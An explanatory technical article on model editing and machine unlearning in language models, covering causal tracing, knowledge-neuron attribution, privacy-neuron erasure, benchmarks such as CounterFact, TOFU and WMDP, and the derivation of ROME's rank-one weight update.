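# Model Editing and Machine Unlearning: Shared Methods, Opposite Objectives and Side Effects

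## What model editing and machine unlearning each try to do

Model editing and machine unlearning both change what a language model has learned without retraining it from scratch. Model editing changes the model so that it gives a chosen new answer about a fact and otherwise behaves as before. Machine unlearning removes chosen knowledge or the influence of chosen training data from the model.

A competent language model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to illustrate ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), an editing method that makes the model answer "Paris" instead. The goal of unlearning the same fact is to leave the model unable to supply the city, without teaching it a replacement.

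### How a transformer completes a sentence

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). To write a longer passage, the software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A fact therefore shows up in the probabilities. After the Space Needle prompt, for example, "Seattle" has a high probability and "Paris" a low one.

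The computation starts by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on which Meng and colleagues ran their main experiments. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. Each layer produces its hidden states by adding two contributions to those of the layer before:

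$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $i$ is the token position and $l$ is the layer. The term $a$ comes from attention, which gathers information from the current position and the ones before it. The term $m$ comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, a feed-forward block that processes each position separately. It multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the outcome by a second matrix. Each intermediate number is a neuron. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into the next-token probabilities.

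In the running example, the subject comes early in the sentence, but the model makes its prediction from the hidden state at "of", the last word. Only attention moves information between positions, so anything the model retrieves while processing "Space Needle" must reach "of" through attention. An MLP layer can add information about the landmark at "Needle", and attention can then carry it forward.

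The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights, which training adjusts. In a database, an operator can find the row for the Space Needle and overwrite the city, but a transformer has no such row. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) points out that a transformer's knowledge is only implicit, that its answers depend on how one phrases the question, and that its knowledge is hard to catalogue or update.

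Researchers write the fact to be edited as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in, Seattle). The prompt expresses the subject and relation, and the model's next token fills in the object. An edit replaces o with a new object o*, which gives (Space Needle, is in, Paris). The triple does not perfectly match how the model stores facts. A person who learns that the Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle can also name it when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, but Meng and colleagues found that GPT stores the two directions of a fact separately, so changing both takes two edits.

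### Model editing: motives and demands

Model editing began as a way to correct facts that a model had learned wrongly or that had gone out of date, such as the names of heads of state. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) defined the task this way in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*. One of their models gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, and they edited it to answer "Windhoek". *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of an outdated fact, in which a model trained in 2019 may still assign a higher probability to Theresa May than to Boris Johnson as the British prime minister. Retraining would fix either error, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every correction.

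Meng and colleagues built ROME chiefly to test a theory of where GPT stores facts. They reasoned that if they knew where a fact was stored, they should be able to rewrite it there. ROME edits one fact at a time, and they did not intend it for large-scale use.

Whatever the motive, an edit has to meet three demands, for which Mitchell and colleagues give the usual names:

- Reliability: the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit.
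- Generality: it also gives the new answer to rewordings, such as "Which city is home to the Space Needle?"
- Locality: its output on unrelated inputs stays as it was.

A method can easily meet some of these requirements at the expense of others. De Cao and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning, which here means training the model further on the single corrected example. When they fine-tuned only the first layer of a fact-checking model, it gave the revised answer every time on the original wording but on only 42% of paraphrases. When they fine-tuned all layers of a question-answering model, it gave the revised answer every time on the original wording and on most paraphrases, but it kept only about 68% of its other answers. Both procedures would have scored 100% if tested only on the edited prompt.

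Meng and colleagues turned these demands into comparisons of probabilities. After the edit, the new object should be more probable than the old one, P(o*) > P(o), on both the original prompt and its paraphrases. For neighbouring facts, the old object should remain more probable, so another landmark that really is in Seattle should still have P(Seattle) > P(Paris). These tests are rather lenient, since an edited model passes the first with "Paris" at 2% and "Seattle" at 1%. The average size of the gap, which they also report, is therefore worth reading alongside the pass rate.

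### Machine unlearning: motives and demands

Unlearning is the older term, and it did not start with language models. In 2015, Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* applied it to systems such as spam filters, malware detectors and recommendation engines. One motive was privacy. The European Union's highest court had recently recognised a "right to be forgotten", and by October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling. Cao and Yang also wanted to undo the damage when attackers plant false training data, and to remove other incorrect entries.

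The simplest way to make a model forget data is to delete the data and train again. Retraining one malware detector took more than a day. Cao and Yang cut the time to under a second by rewriting the learning algorithm so that it used the training data only through a small number of sums. To forget an example, they subtract its contribution from each sum and recompute the model. Large neural networks cannot be reduced to a few sums in this way, because each training step depends on the weights from all the earlier steps. Unlearning in language models is therefore mostly approximate.

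Data-protection law continued to motivate work on unlearning. cleverhans' *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020), a blog post by unlearning researchers, raised the question of what an organisation should do with a trained model when users exercise their right under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to have their data deleted. Copyright raises a similar question about books and articles that developers used without a licence.

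Another motive for unlearning is safety. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Developers usually train models to refuse requests for such knowledge, but users have found prompts that get round the refusal. If unlearning has really removed the knowledge, these prompts gain an attacker little. But defenders and scientists need much of the same knowledge, so Li and colleagues suggest that developers could give the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for approved users.

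These motives call for removing different things. A privacy request concerns particular data, while a safety measure concerns a body of knowledge, whichever documents it came from. Removing the influence of particular data can leave the knowledge in place. Suppose a publisher asks a developer to remove the influence of one Seattle guidebook. A model trained without that guidebook would still place the Space Needle in Seattle, because many other pages contain that fact. A model that had unlearned the guidebook perfectly should do the same. Removing the fact itself is a much larger job. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoid this difficulty in *TOFU* by concentrating on private individuals who appear in only a few documents. They doubt that it makes sense for a model to forget a former president or a pop star.

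Maini and colleagues also supply the usual terms for what unlearning must do. The forget set contains the examples the model should lose, and the retain set contains those it should keep. Maini and colleagues consider unlearning successful if the model behaves as though it had never trained on the forget set. One can check this by comparing the model with a reference model retrained without those examples.

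There are clear parallels with editing, and Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, write both tasks as one pair of conditions. Let θ be the weights before the change and θ′ the weights after it. Let Q⁺ be the inputs on which the answer should change and Q⁻ the inputs on which it should not, and let d measure how far apart two sets of output probabilities are. Then:

$$d\big(p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x),\, q_{\text{target}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \le \eta^{+} \quad \text{for } x \in Q^{+}$$

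$$d\big(p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x),\, p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for } x \in Q^{-}$$

The small numbers η⁺ and ε set how much error is allowed. For an edit, the target distribution q puts its weight on "Paris". For unlearning, q is neutral, so no city stands out. Both cases include paraphrases in Q⁺.

Both conditions concern only what the model outputs, but unlearning should ideally also remove every trace of the fact from inside the model. For someone correcting an outdated fact, a trace of "Seattle" in the weights does little harm as long as the model reliably says "Paris". For someone who has promised to erase personal data, or who fears that an attacker will extract the recipe for a pathogen, a remaining trace may mean that the unlearning has failed. Maini and colleagues point out that when a model declines to answer questions about a person, we still don't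 know whether someone could extract the information.

### The test sets

Much of the evidence on the two tasks comes from five sets of test questions. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for editing, has 21,919 records. Each record pairs a true fact with a false replacement to which the model initially assigns a lower probability, and includes paraphrases and prompts about neighbouring subjects.

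The other standard dataset for model editing, zsRE, began as training data for systems that extract facts from text. In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) paid crowd workers to phrase each relation as several questions. De Cao and colleagues adopted the dataset because those rewordings can be used to test whether an edit still holds when a question is phrased differently.

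TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) is an unlearning benchmark with 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the model cannot have learned about them from any other data.

TOFU's fictional authors have almost no connection with one another, so PISTOL, from *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), generates invented sales and employment contracts in which the same companies recur. The sample in *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) has 400 question-answer pairs.

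WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests for hazardous knowledge that a model learned in its original training. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions are meant to test knowledge closely related to dangerous information without revealing that information.

TOFU and WMDP are still used regularly. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models, and *ICCU* (2026) uses both in its experiments.

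Whether damage shows up can depend on the test set. The zsRE records that Meng and colleagues used test locality with a randomly chosen unrelated fact. Unedited GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of these correctly, and after editing the figure stayed between 23.2% and 24.9% for every method they tried. On CounterFact's neighbouring facts, the unedited model preferred the true object 78.1% of the time. After editing, the figure ranged from 75.4% with ROME down to 5.5% with the worst method. The two scores measure slightly different things, but a reader who saw only the zsRE figures would have concluded that no method did harm.

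### Locate, then change

Many methods for both tasks first score parts of the model by how much they matter for a fact, a step called localization, and then change the weights in the parts that score highest. Meng and colleagues located facts by causal tracing, which corrupts the subject in the input, restores one internal state and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers. The results pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject, and their editing method, ROME, changes a weight matrix in one of those layers. An earlier method, Knowledge Neurons, uses gradients to score how much individual neurons contribute to an answer and then alters the weights attached to the neurons it selects.

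Some methods skip the first step. De Cao et al. and Mitchell et al. each train a second, smaller network to predict the weight change required for an edit. In unlearning, the simplest approach is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set and can adjust weights throughout the model.

Methods that do locate the knowledge first can often serve either purpose. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) even classes unlearning as a specialised branch of editing. In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hossain and Kagal (2025) applied ROME to TOFU's forget set. ROME needs a new answer to write in, so they had to invent one for each question they wanted the model to forget. They tried three kinds of answer: the word "dummy", a plausible but false answer, and a reply in which the model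 says it has no information about the books of the author in question.

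## Experiments that locate a fact inside a model

After the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The model must have retrieved the city somewhere in its 28 layers, and researchers have two main ways of finding out where. Causal tracing scores hidden states, and neuron attribution scores individual neurons in the MLP layers. Both methods came from attempts to explain how models recall facts.

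### Causal tracing, step by step

Meng and colleagues adapted causal tracing from causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique for measuring how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, applied it to the Space Needle prompt in GPT-J. It takes three kinds of run:

1. Clean run. The researchers feed in the prompt as it stands, save the hidden state at every token position and layer, and record the probability of the right answer. Here it is 0.923.
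2. Corrupted run. They feed in the same prompt but add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, which are the vectors that the model looks up for each token before the first layer. GPT-J splits "The Space Needle" into "The", "Space", "Need" and "le", and all four receive noise. The words "is in the city of" stay intact, so the prompt still asks for a city, but the model has lost track of the landmark. "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
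3. Restored run. They repeat the corrupted run, but at one position and one layer they overwrite the hidden state with the one they saved from the clean run. The remaining layers then run as usual. The researchers do this for each position and layer in turn.

Let $\mathbb{P}[o]$ be the probability of the right object in the clean run, $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $\mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ its probability when the researchers restore the state at position $i$ and layer $l$. The total effect (TE) is what the noise destroys, and the indirect effect (IE) is what one restored state brings back:

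$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

$$\text{IE} = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

For the Space Needle, the total effect is 0.922. If restoring some state raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462, that state's indirect effect would be 0.461, or half the total. Hase and colleagues divide the indirect effect by the total effect so that they can compare facts that the model predicts with different levels of confidence.

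A high indirect effect means that the restored state carries enough information about the subject, in a form that later layers can use, to bring back the answer even though the subject's embeddings are still noisy. A low indirect effect may mean either that the state is irrelevant or that the information is spread across several states, none of which is enough alone.

### Where the answer appears in GPT-2 XL

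Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. To find facts the model could complete correctly, they had it continue prompts from CounterFact and kept those where the right object appeared before any other capitalised word. For each prompt, they drew ten samples of noise with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. The right object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

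Restoring a state had a large effect in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which was expected because the prediction is read from there. The other, a new finding, was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where the average indirect effect reached 8.7 points at layer 15. GPT-2 XL has 480 hidden states for a ten-token prompt, and restoring just one of them recovered almost half of what the noise had destroyed. The last subject token makes sense as a location because it is the first position where the model has processed the whole name.

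Attention and MLP layers both add to the hidden state, so this result alone does not show which of them supplied the information. Meng and colleagues therefore also restored the two kinds of output separately. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. Hase and colleagues used the same window size for the Space Needle. With these windows, the average indirect effect at the last subject token reached 6.6 points for the MLP layers, against 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. The MLP result is the main evidence that MLP layers recall facts, but it points to a band covering about a fifth of the network's depth rather than to a single layer.

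### Freezing the MLP layers

Meng and colleagues then tested whether the effect of a restored state depends on the MLP layers that come after it. They recorded each MLP layer's output at the last subject token in the corrupted run. They restored a clean state at that token, as before, but held the MLP outputs there at the recorded values. If the restored state acts through those MLP layers, its effect should disappear.

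Freezing the MLP outputs made a difference for states in the lowest layers, but little difference for states in higher layers. When the researchers froze attention in the same way, they saw no such change between low and high layers. A natural reading is that a clean state in an early layer identifies the landmark in the prompt, and the middle MLP layers then turn this into facts about the landmark. A state from a higher layer would already contain those facts, so it would no longer depend on the MLP layers.

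Meng and colleagues hypothesised from these results that each middle MLP layer takes in a representation of the subject and outputs properties that the model has memorised about it. They proposed that these outputs add up over several layers, and that attention in the higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well, which is why ROME changes only one layer.

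### How far the pattern holds

Meng and colleagues found the same concentration at the last subject token in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, but it peaked at different layers. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers at that token also had a visible effect. They suggest that attention weights may play a larger part in storing facts in these two models.

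The pattern also persisted when they corrupted an extra token after the subject or drew the noise from a different distribution. But the noise has to be strong. With noise of only one standard deviation, the total effect was so small that they could hardly detect any indirect effects.

Individual facts don't all follow the average pattern. When GPT-2 XL names Microsoft as the developer of Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", the first word of the name. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it is "Mitsubishi". In another case, no MLP window inside a person's name stood out, and the model seemed to guess from the word "performing" in the prompt that the person played the piano. The best layer also varies. At the last subject token, restoring the state that worked best for each fact raised the average probability of the right answer to 19.5%, an indirect effect of about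 11 percentage points. The effect was 8.7 points when the same layer was used for every fact.

These experiments provide good evidence about which states carry an answer while the model processes a prompt, but not about which weights to change. A hidden state exists only during one run, whereas every prompt passes through the same weights. Even if the middle MLP layers supply "Seattle", an editor could leave them alone and make a later layer add a stronger signal for "Paris". Using a trace to choose weights means assuming that the best place to overwrite a fact is where the model retrieves it. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption and found that a fact's tracing scores are almost useless for predicting which layer is best to edit.

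### Scoring single neurons

A year before causal tracing, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) tried to locate facts at a much finer scale, in individual neurons, in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They used a version of BERT, a transformer that fills in a blank using the words on both sides, with 12 layers and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. They estimated how much each neuron at the position of the blank in "The capital of Ireland is ___" contributed to the answer "Dublin".

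Their score uses integrated gradients, a general method for dividing a network's output among the things that produced it. Let $\overline{w}_i^{(l)}$ be the value that neuron $i$ in layer $l$ takes when the model processes prompt $x$, and let $P_x(v)$ be the probability of the right answer when the researchers set that neuron to $v$ instead. Then:

$$\text{Attr}\big(w_i^{(l)}\big) = \overline{w}_i^{(l)} \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial P_x\big(\alpha\, \overline{w}_i^{(l)}\big)}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}\, d\alpha$$

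As α goes from 0 to 1, the neuron rises from zero to its normal value, and the integral accumulates the gradient along the way. The gradient at the normal value alone could mislead, because a neuron that has already pushed the answer close to certainty shows little response to a further nudge. For a single neuron, the formula works out to $P_x(\overline{w}_i^{(l)}) - P_x(0)$, which is the probability that the answer would lose if the neuron were silent. In practice, Dai and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over $m = 20$ equal steps:

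$$\text{Attr}\big(w_i^{(l)}\big) \approx \frac{\overline{w}_i^{(l)}}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P_x\big(\tfrac{k}{m}\, \overline{w}_i^{(l)}\big)}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}$$

Neuron attribution measures the effect of removing one piece from an undamaged run, the reverse of causal tracing, which adds one clean piece to a damaged run.

A neuron can score highly for reasons unrelated to Dublin, such as the grammar of the prompt. To remove such neurons, Dai and colleagues wrote each fact in about nine ways on average. For each wording, they selected the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score, then kept only those shared by most wordings. They first required a neuron to appear in 70% of the wordings, then adjusted this figure for each relation until facts had between two and five neurons on average.

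This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. As a baseline, the researchers ranked neurons by how active they were. This picked out many of the same neurons whatever the fact, so even facts with different relations shared 1.92.

When they then set a fact's neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer fell by 29.03% on average, and when they doubled the neurons' activity, it rose by 31.17%. The same changes to the baseline's neurons lowered it by 1.47% and 1.27%, respectively. These changes are relative, so a 29% drop takes an answer's probability from 0.50 to about 0.36, and the model may well still give that answer. The intervention shows that the neurons contribute to the answer, but most of its probability remains without them.

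The neurons also tended to respond to the fact in ordinary text. Dai and colleagues collected web passages and found that the neurons' average activation was 0.485 on passages that mention both the subject and the object, against 0.019 on passages that mention only the subject. For Dublin, the neurons responded strongly to a sentence calling it the capital of Ireland and hardly at all to a sentence about enjoying "Dublin experience" in Ireland's famed city. This evidence is correlational, but it is consistent with the results of the interventions.

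Niu and colleagues are more sceptical. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), they used the same kind of attribution to find neurons for grammatical patterns, which suggests that the procedure is not specific to factual knowledge. They also found that changing the neurons usually shifts probabilities without changing which answer is most likely.

Neuron attribution and causal tracing also point to different parts of the network. Most of the neurons Dai and colleagues identified are in BERT's top layers, while the traces of GPT-2 XL highlight the middle layers. Some of this difference may come from where each team looked. Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank, where the answer appears, and Meng and colleagues also found strong effects in the last layers at the position of the prediction. But when Meng and colleagues applied integrated gradients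 to hidden states throughout GPT-2 XL, the resulting maps were scattered and highlighted neither the last subject token nor the middle MLP layers.

### One set of neurons for updating and erasing

Dai and colleagues used their neurons for both of the operations that later became separate fields. Each neuron has a row in the second matrix of its MLP layer, and this row is the vector that the neuron adds to the layer's output when it is active. To update a fact, they changed the row $v_i$ of each selected neuron:

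$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - \lambda_1 \mathbf{t} + \lambda_2 \mathbf{t}'$$

Here $\mathbf{t}$ and $\mathbf{t}'$ are the embeddings of the old and the new answer, and the researchers set $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 8$. They tested this on ten facts from each relation, changing about four neurons per fact and excluding neurons shared by many facts of the same relation. The old answer stopped being the top prediction in 48.5% of cases, and the new answer became the top prediction in 34.4%. When they changed the same number of random neurons, the figures were 4.7% and 0%.

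So in about 14% of cases, the model stopped giving the old answer without adopting the new one. This is a failure if the goal was to edit the fact, but it might count as a success if the goal was to make the model forget it.

Dai and colleagues tried to erase whole relations from a model. They chose four that often concern private information, found the 20 neurons that appeared most often among each relation's facts, and set the rows of those neurons to zero. They measured the result by perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the right answer. A perplexity of 28 means the model is roughly as unsure as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely words.

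| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change | Change for other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1450.0 | 2996.0 | +106.6% | +1.1% |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +36.7% | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2279.0 | 5202.0 | +128.2% | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58.0 | 140.0 | +141.2% | +10.1% |

The damage is clearly selective, but it is much less clear that the change removed anything the model could predict well. Perplexity was already very high for places of birth and occupations before the change. It was lowest for citizenship, where it rose by only about a third. Dai and colleagues present both studies as a proof of concept.

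### Privacy neurons

In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) turned the erasing experiment into a privacy tool. They fine-tuned BERT on the Enron emails, a public collection of more than 500,000 messages from the collapsed energy company, and then tried to make it forget 20 phone numbers it had memorised. Dai and colleagues' score handles one-token answers, but a phone number takes several tokens, so Wu and colleagues added up each neuron's contributions across all of the number's tokens. They then set the 200 highest-scoring neurons to zero.

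To measure how far the model gives away a number $c$, they used a quantity called exposure:

$$e = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 \text{Rank}(c)$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible numbers, and the rank is the true number's position when the model orders them all from most to least likely. If the true number comes first among a million candidates, the exposure is about 20, and each point lost doubles its rank. Zeroing the neurons reduced average exposure from 15.74 to 9.78, which moves a typical number about 60 times further down the list. The model's perplexity on other Enron emails rose only from 3.07 to 3.11. However, a BERT model that had never trained on the emails had an exposure of only 1.58, so much of the memorised information remained accessible.

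Wu and colleagues also ran a control to measure how much the localization itself contributes. In this comparison, exposure fell from 15.54 to 9.78 with their own neurons, 10.75 with neurons chosen by Dai and colleagues' method, and 12.48 with 200 random neurons. Localization helped, but the random neurons achieved more than half of the reduction that Wu and colleagues' neurons did.

Rewording the prompt weakened the effect much more. The training emails introduced the numbers with "Contact me at", and with this prompt exposure fell from 12.52 to 9.77. With "You can call me at", it fell only from 13.04 to 12.84. A drop of 0.2 offers little protection against an attacker who rephrases the prompt, though Wu and colleagues describe the method as robust because exposure fell for every wording. The neurons seem to have been tied to the wording as well as the phone number.

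The method also did poorly on large requests. For 1,000 phone numbers, the researchers zeroed 2,000 neurons and reduced exposure only from 8.32 to 8.03, while perplexity on other emails rose to 3.81.

### Attribution as a guide for training

More recent methods tend to use attribution to choose which weights may change, then change them through training. In *SIMU*, Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025) extend Wu and colleagues' detector to models that generate text from left to right. They score each MLP neuron on the forget set and mark it as critical if its score exceeds a chosen fraction of the highest score in its layer. Then they train the model to do worse on the forget set and well on the retain set. This training can change the attention layers, but within the MLP layers it can change only the weights of the critical neurons.

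On TOFU, restricting training to critical neurons seems to involve a trade-off between forgetting and retention. Before unlearning, Llama 2 7B scored about 85% on both the forget set and the retain set. Ordinary training with the same objective and optimiser reduced these scores to 10.25% and 72.25%. Restricted training reduced them to 20% and 78%, so the model retained more but forgot less. With a smaller model, OLMo-1B, the restriction led to more forgetting and slightly less retention. The evidence for the restriction is stronger on LUME, a benchmark that includes invented personal details and creative texts. Llama 2 answered none of LUME's forget-set knowledge questions under either procedure, but it scored 71% on the retain set with the restriction and 62% without it. These experiments compared restricted training only with unrestricted training, so they do not show whether a random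 selection of the same number of neurons would have worked as well.

Causal tracing is also used in unlearning. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, use it to choose a block of neighbouring MLP layers, which they then train so that the hidden states for forget-set text turn away from their original direction. In their WMDP experiments, tracing took between two and three hours per model, while one pass of unlearning took six to eight minutes. They therefore trace each model only once, with the 1,000 general facts from Meng and colleagues, and reuse the result for whatever they want to remove. They justify this by showing that the tracing scores are distributed similarly across the layers on different datasets.

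The choice of layers mattered. Fang and colleagues used tracing to select layers 6 to 9. Neighbouring choices between layers 4 and 9 also worked well, but layers 12 to 15 and 21 to 24 did not remove the knowledge effectively. On Zephyr-7B, their method reduced accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 63.82% to 29.92%, where guessing would give 25%, and general knowledge fell by only about one point. RMU, an earlier method whose designers found their layers by trial and error, achieved 29.22% on biosecurity and nearly the same general knowledge. Fang and colleagues' method did much better than RMU on Qwen-3-8B, but the two methods also train towards different objectives, so the layer choice may not be the reason.

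*ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) selects layers with the same 1,000 facts, then applies an editing-style update that makes the model respond to the unwanted prompt with a neutral token, such as the end-of-text token. Both methods use tracing to find the layers where a model generally recalls facts, but neither traces the particular fact it is meant to remove.

*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) starts from the knowledge to be removed. It scores the connections inside the model by integrating gradients between paired WMDP biosecurity prompts, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. The five MLP layers with the highest scores in Llama-3.1-8B were 30, 14, 31, 19 and 29. None of these is near the block from layer 4 to layer 9 that worked best for Fang and colleagues, even though both teams wanted to remove the same kind of knowledge. The prompts and scores differ, and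 the models may too, so it is hard to say which difference explains the disagreement. At the very least, the answer to where the model stores biosecurity knowledge still depends on the method used to find it.

A neuron with a high score may also support knowledge the model should keep. *CLUE* (2025) therefore traces one circuit, a small network of connected neurons, for what the model should forget and another for what it should keep. It then sorts the neurons into those to forget, those to retain and those where the two aims conflict, and trains each group differently.

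Attribution can also be useful after unlearning. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) compares neuron scores before and after unlearning, and finds that common methods tend to create neurons that suppress the old answer while leaving many of the neurons that originally contributed to it in place. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) addresses the gap between states and weights in models that handle both images and text. Before choosing which MLP layers to change, it supplements causal tracing with weight transplantation, which tests the weights themselves.

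## One weight update that can insert or suppress a fact

Once a trace has identified an MLP layer, the next step is to decide which of its weights to change and by how much. ROME calculates this with a formula that includes a vector specifying what the layer should output for the subject. Depending on that vector, the same formula either inserts a new city or suppresses the old one.

### The layer as a memory

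Meng and colleagues change only the second matrix of one MLP layer, W. Its input is the list of neuron activations at one token position, and its output is the vector that the layer adds to the hidden state. They treat the input as a key k and the output as a value v, so that W works like a memory that returns a value for each key. Let the columns of K be the keys already stored in the layer and the columns of V the values that belong to them. If training has found the matrix that brings WK as close as possible to V in squared error, then W satisfies

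$$WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$$

The edit calls for a new matrix Ŵ that returns a chosen value v* for the subject's key k* and otherwise fits the old pairs as well as it can:

$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The standard method for a problem with a constraint introduces an unknown vector Λ, the Lagrange multiplier. Setting the derivative to zero gives

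$$\hat{W}KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the condition for W removes V altogether and leaves $(\hat{W}-W)KK^{\top} = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. With $C = KK^{\top}$, which is symmetric and which the derivation assumes to be invertible, this becomes

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

Multiplying both sides by k* and requiring the result to equal v* then fixes Λ:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

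The numerator is the difference between the layer's target output and its current output. The change to W is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives the method its name.

Training probably doesn't leave W at the best possible fit, but the formula doesn't require that. Minimizing the total change in the layer's outputs on K, subject to the same constraint, gives the same update.

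We don't know which keys a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 activation vectors, collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. They sample from all tokens, not only subjects. The scale of C cancels out of the formula, so the estimate only has to be correct up to a constant factor.

### Choosing the key and the value

The key comes from reading the activations at the last token of "The Space Needle". These depend somewhat on the preceding words, so Meng and colleagues place short random texts $x_j$ in front of the subject s and average:

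$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

The implementation uses 20 such texts, each five or ten tokens long. Without them, the method's overall score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

The value takes more work, because nobody knows in advance which vector means "is in Paris". Meng and colleagues find it by gradient descent. They leave the weights alone, overwrite the layer's output at the last subject token with a trial vector z, and adjust z to minimise

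$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log \mathbb{P}_{z}\big[o^* \mid x_j + p\big] \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathbb{P}_{z}[x \mid p'] \,\big\|\, \mathbb{P}[x \mid p']\big)$$

The first term falls as "Paris" becomes more probable after the prompt p. The second limits what they call essence drift, meaning unwanted changes in the subject's other properties. It grows as the model's predictions with and without z diverge on a prompt p′ of the form "The Space Needle is a". The search stops after at most 20 steps, and the final z is v*, which the formula writes into W. On GPT-2 XL, a whole edit takes about two seconds.

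### From insertion to suppression

Inserting a fact and suppressing one differ only in v*, because the new object appears only in the loss used to choose v*. The key, C and the original W are the same whatever the new answer is. The same formula can therefore suppress a fact if v* is chosen to make "Seattle" improbable, or to make the model say it doesn't know.

A toy layer with two neurons and two outputs shows the consequences. Let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so that the layer returns each key unchanged. The first output coordinate stands for Seattle and the second for Paris. The Space Needle has the key (1, 0), and a neighbouring landmark has the key (0.6, 0.8). ROME's update then reduces to $(v_* - k_*)k_*^{\top}$, and the outputs are as follows:

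| | v* | Output for the Space Needle | Output for the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | – | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Insert Paris | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.4) |
| Suppress Seattle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.8) |

The neighbour starts with some Paris in its output only because the toy example has two coordinates, so the changes matter more than the starting values. Both operations erase the neighbour's Seattle component, although neither targets the neighbour. Only the insertion adds 0.6 of Paris. An evaluator who counted how often the neighbour still gives its old answer could find the same damage in both cases, but counting how often it gives the new answer would reveal a problem only after the insertion.

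In this algebra, forgetting by refusal counts as an insertion, and is more like inserting Paris than like plain suppression. Suppose the layer had a third output coordinate for "I don't know", and the edit moved the Space Needle from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1). The neighbour would go from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0, 0.8, 0.6), losing its Seattle component and picking up part of the refusal.

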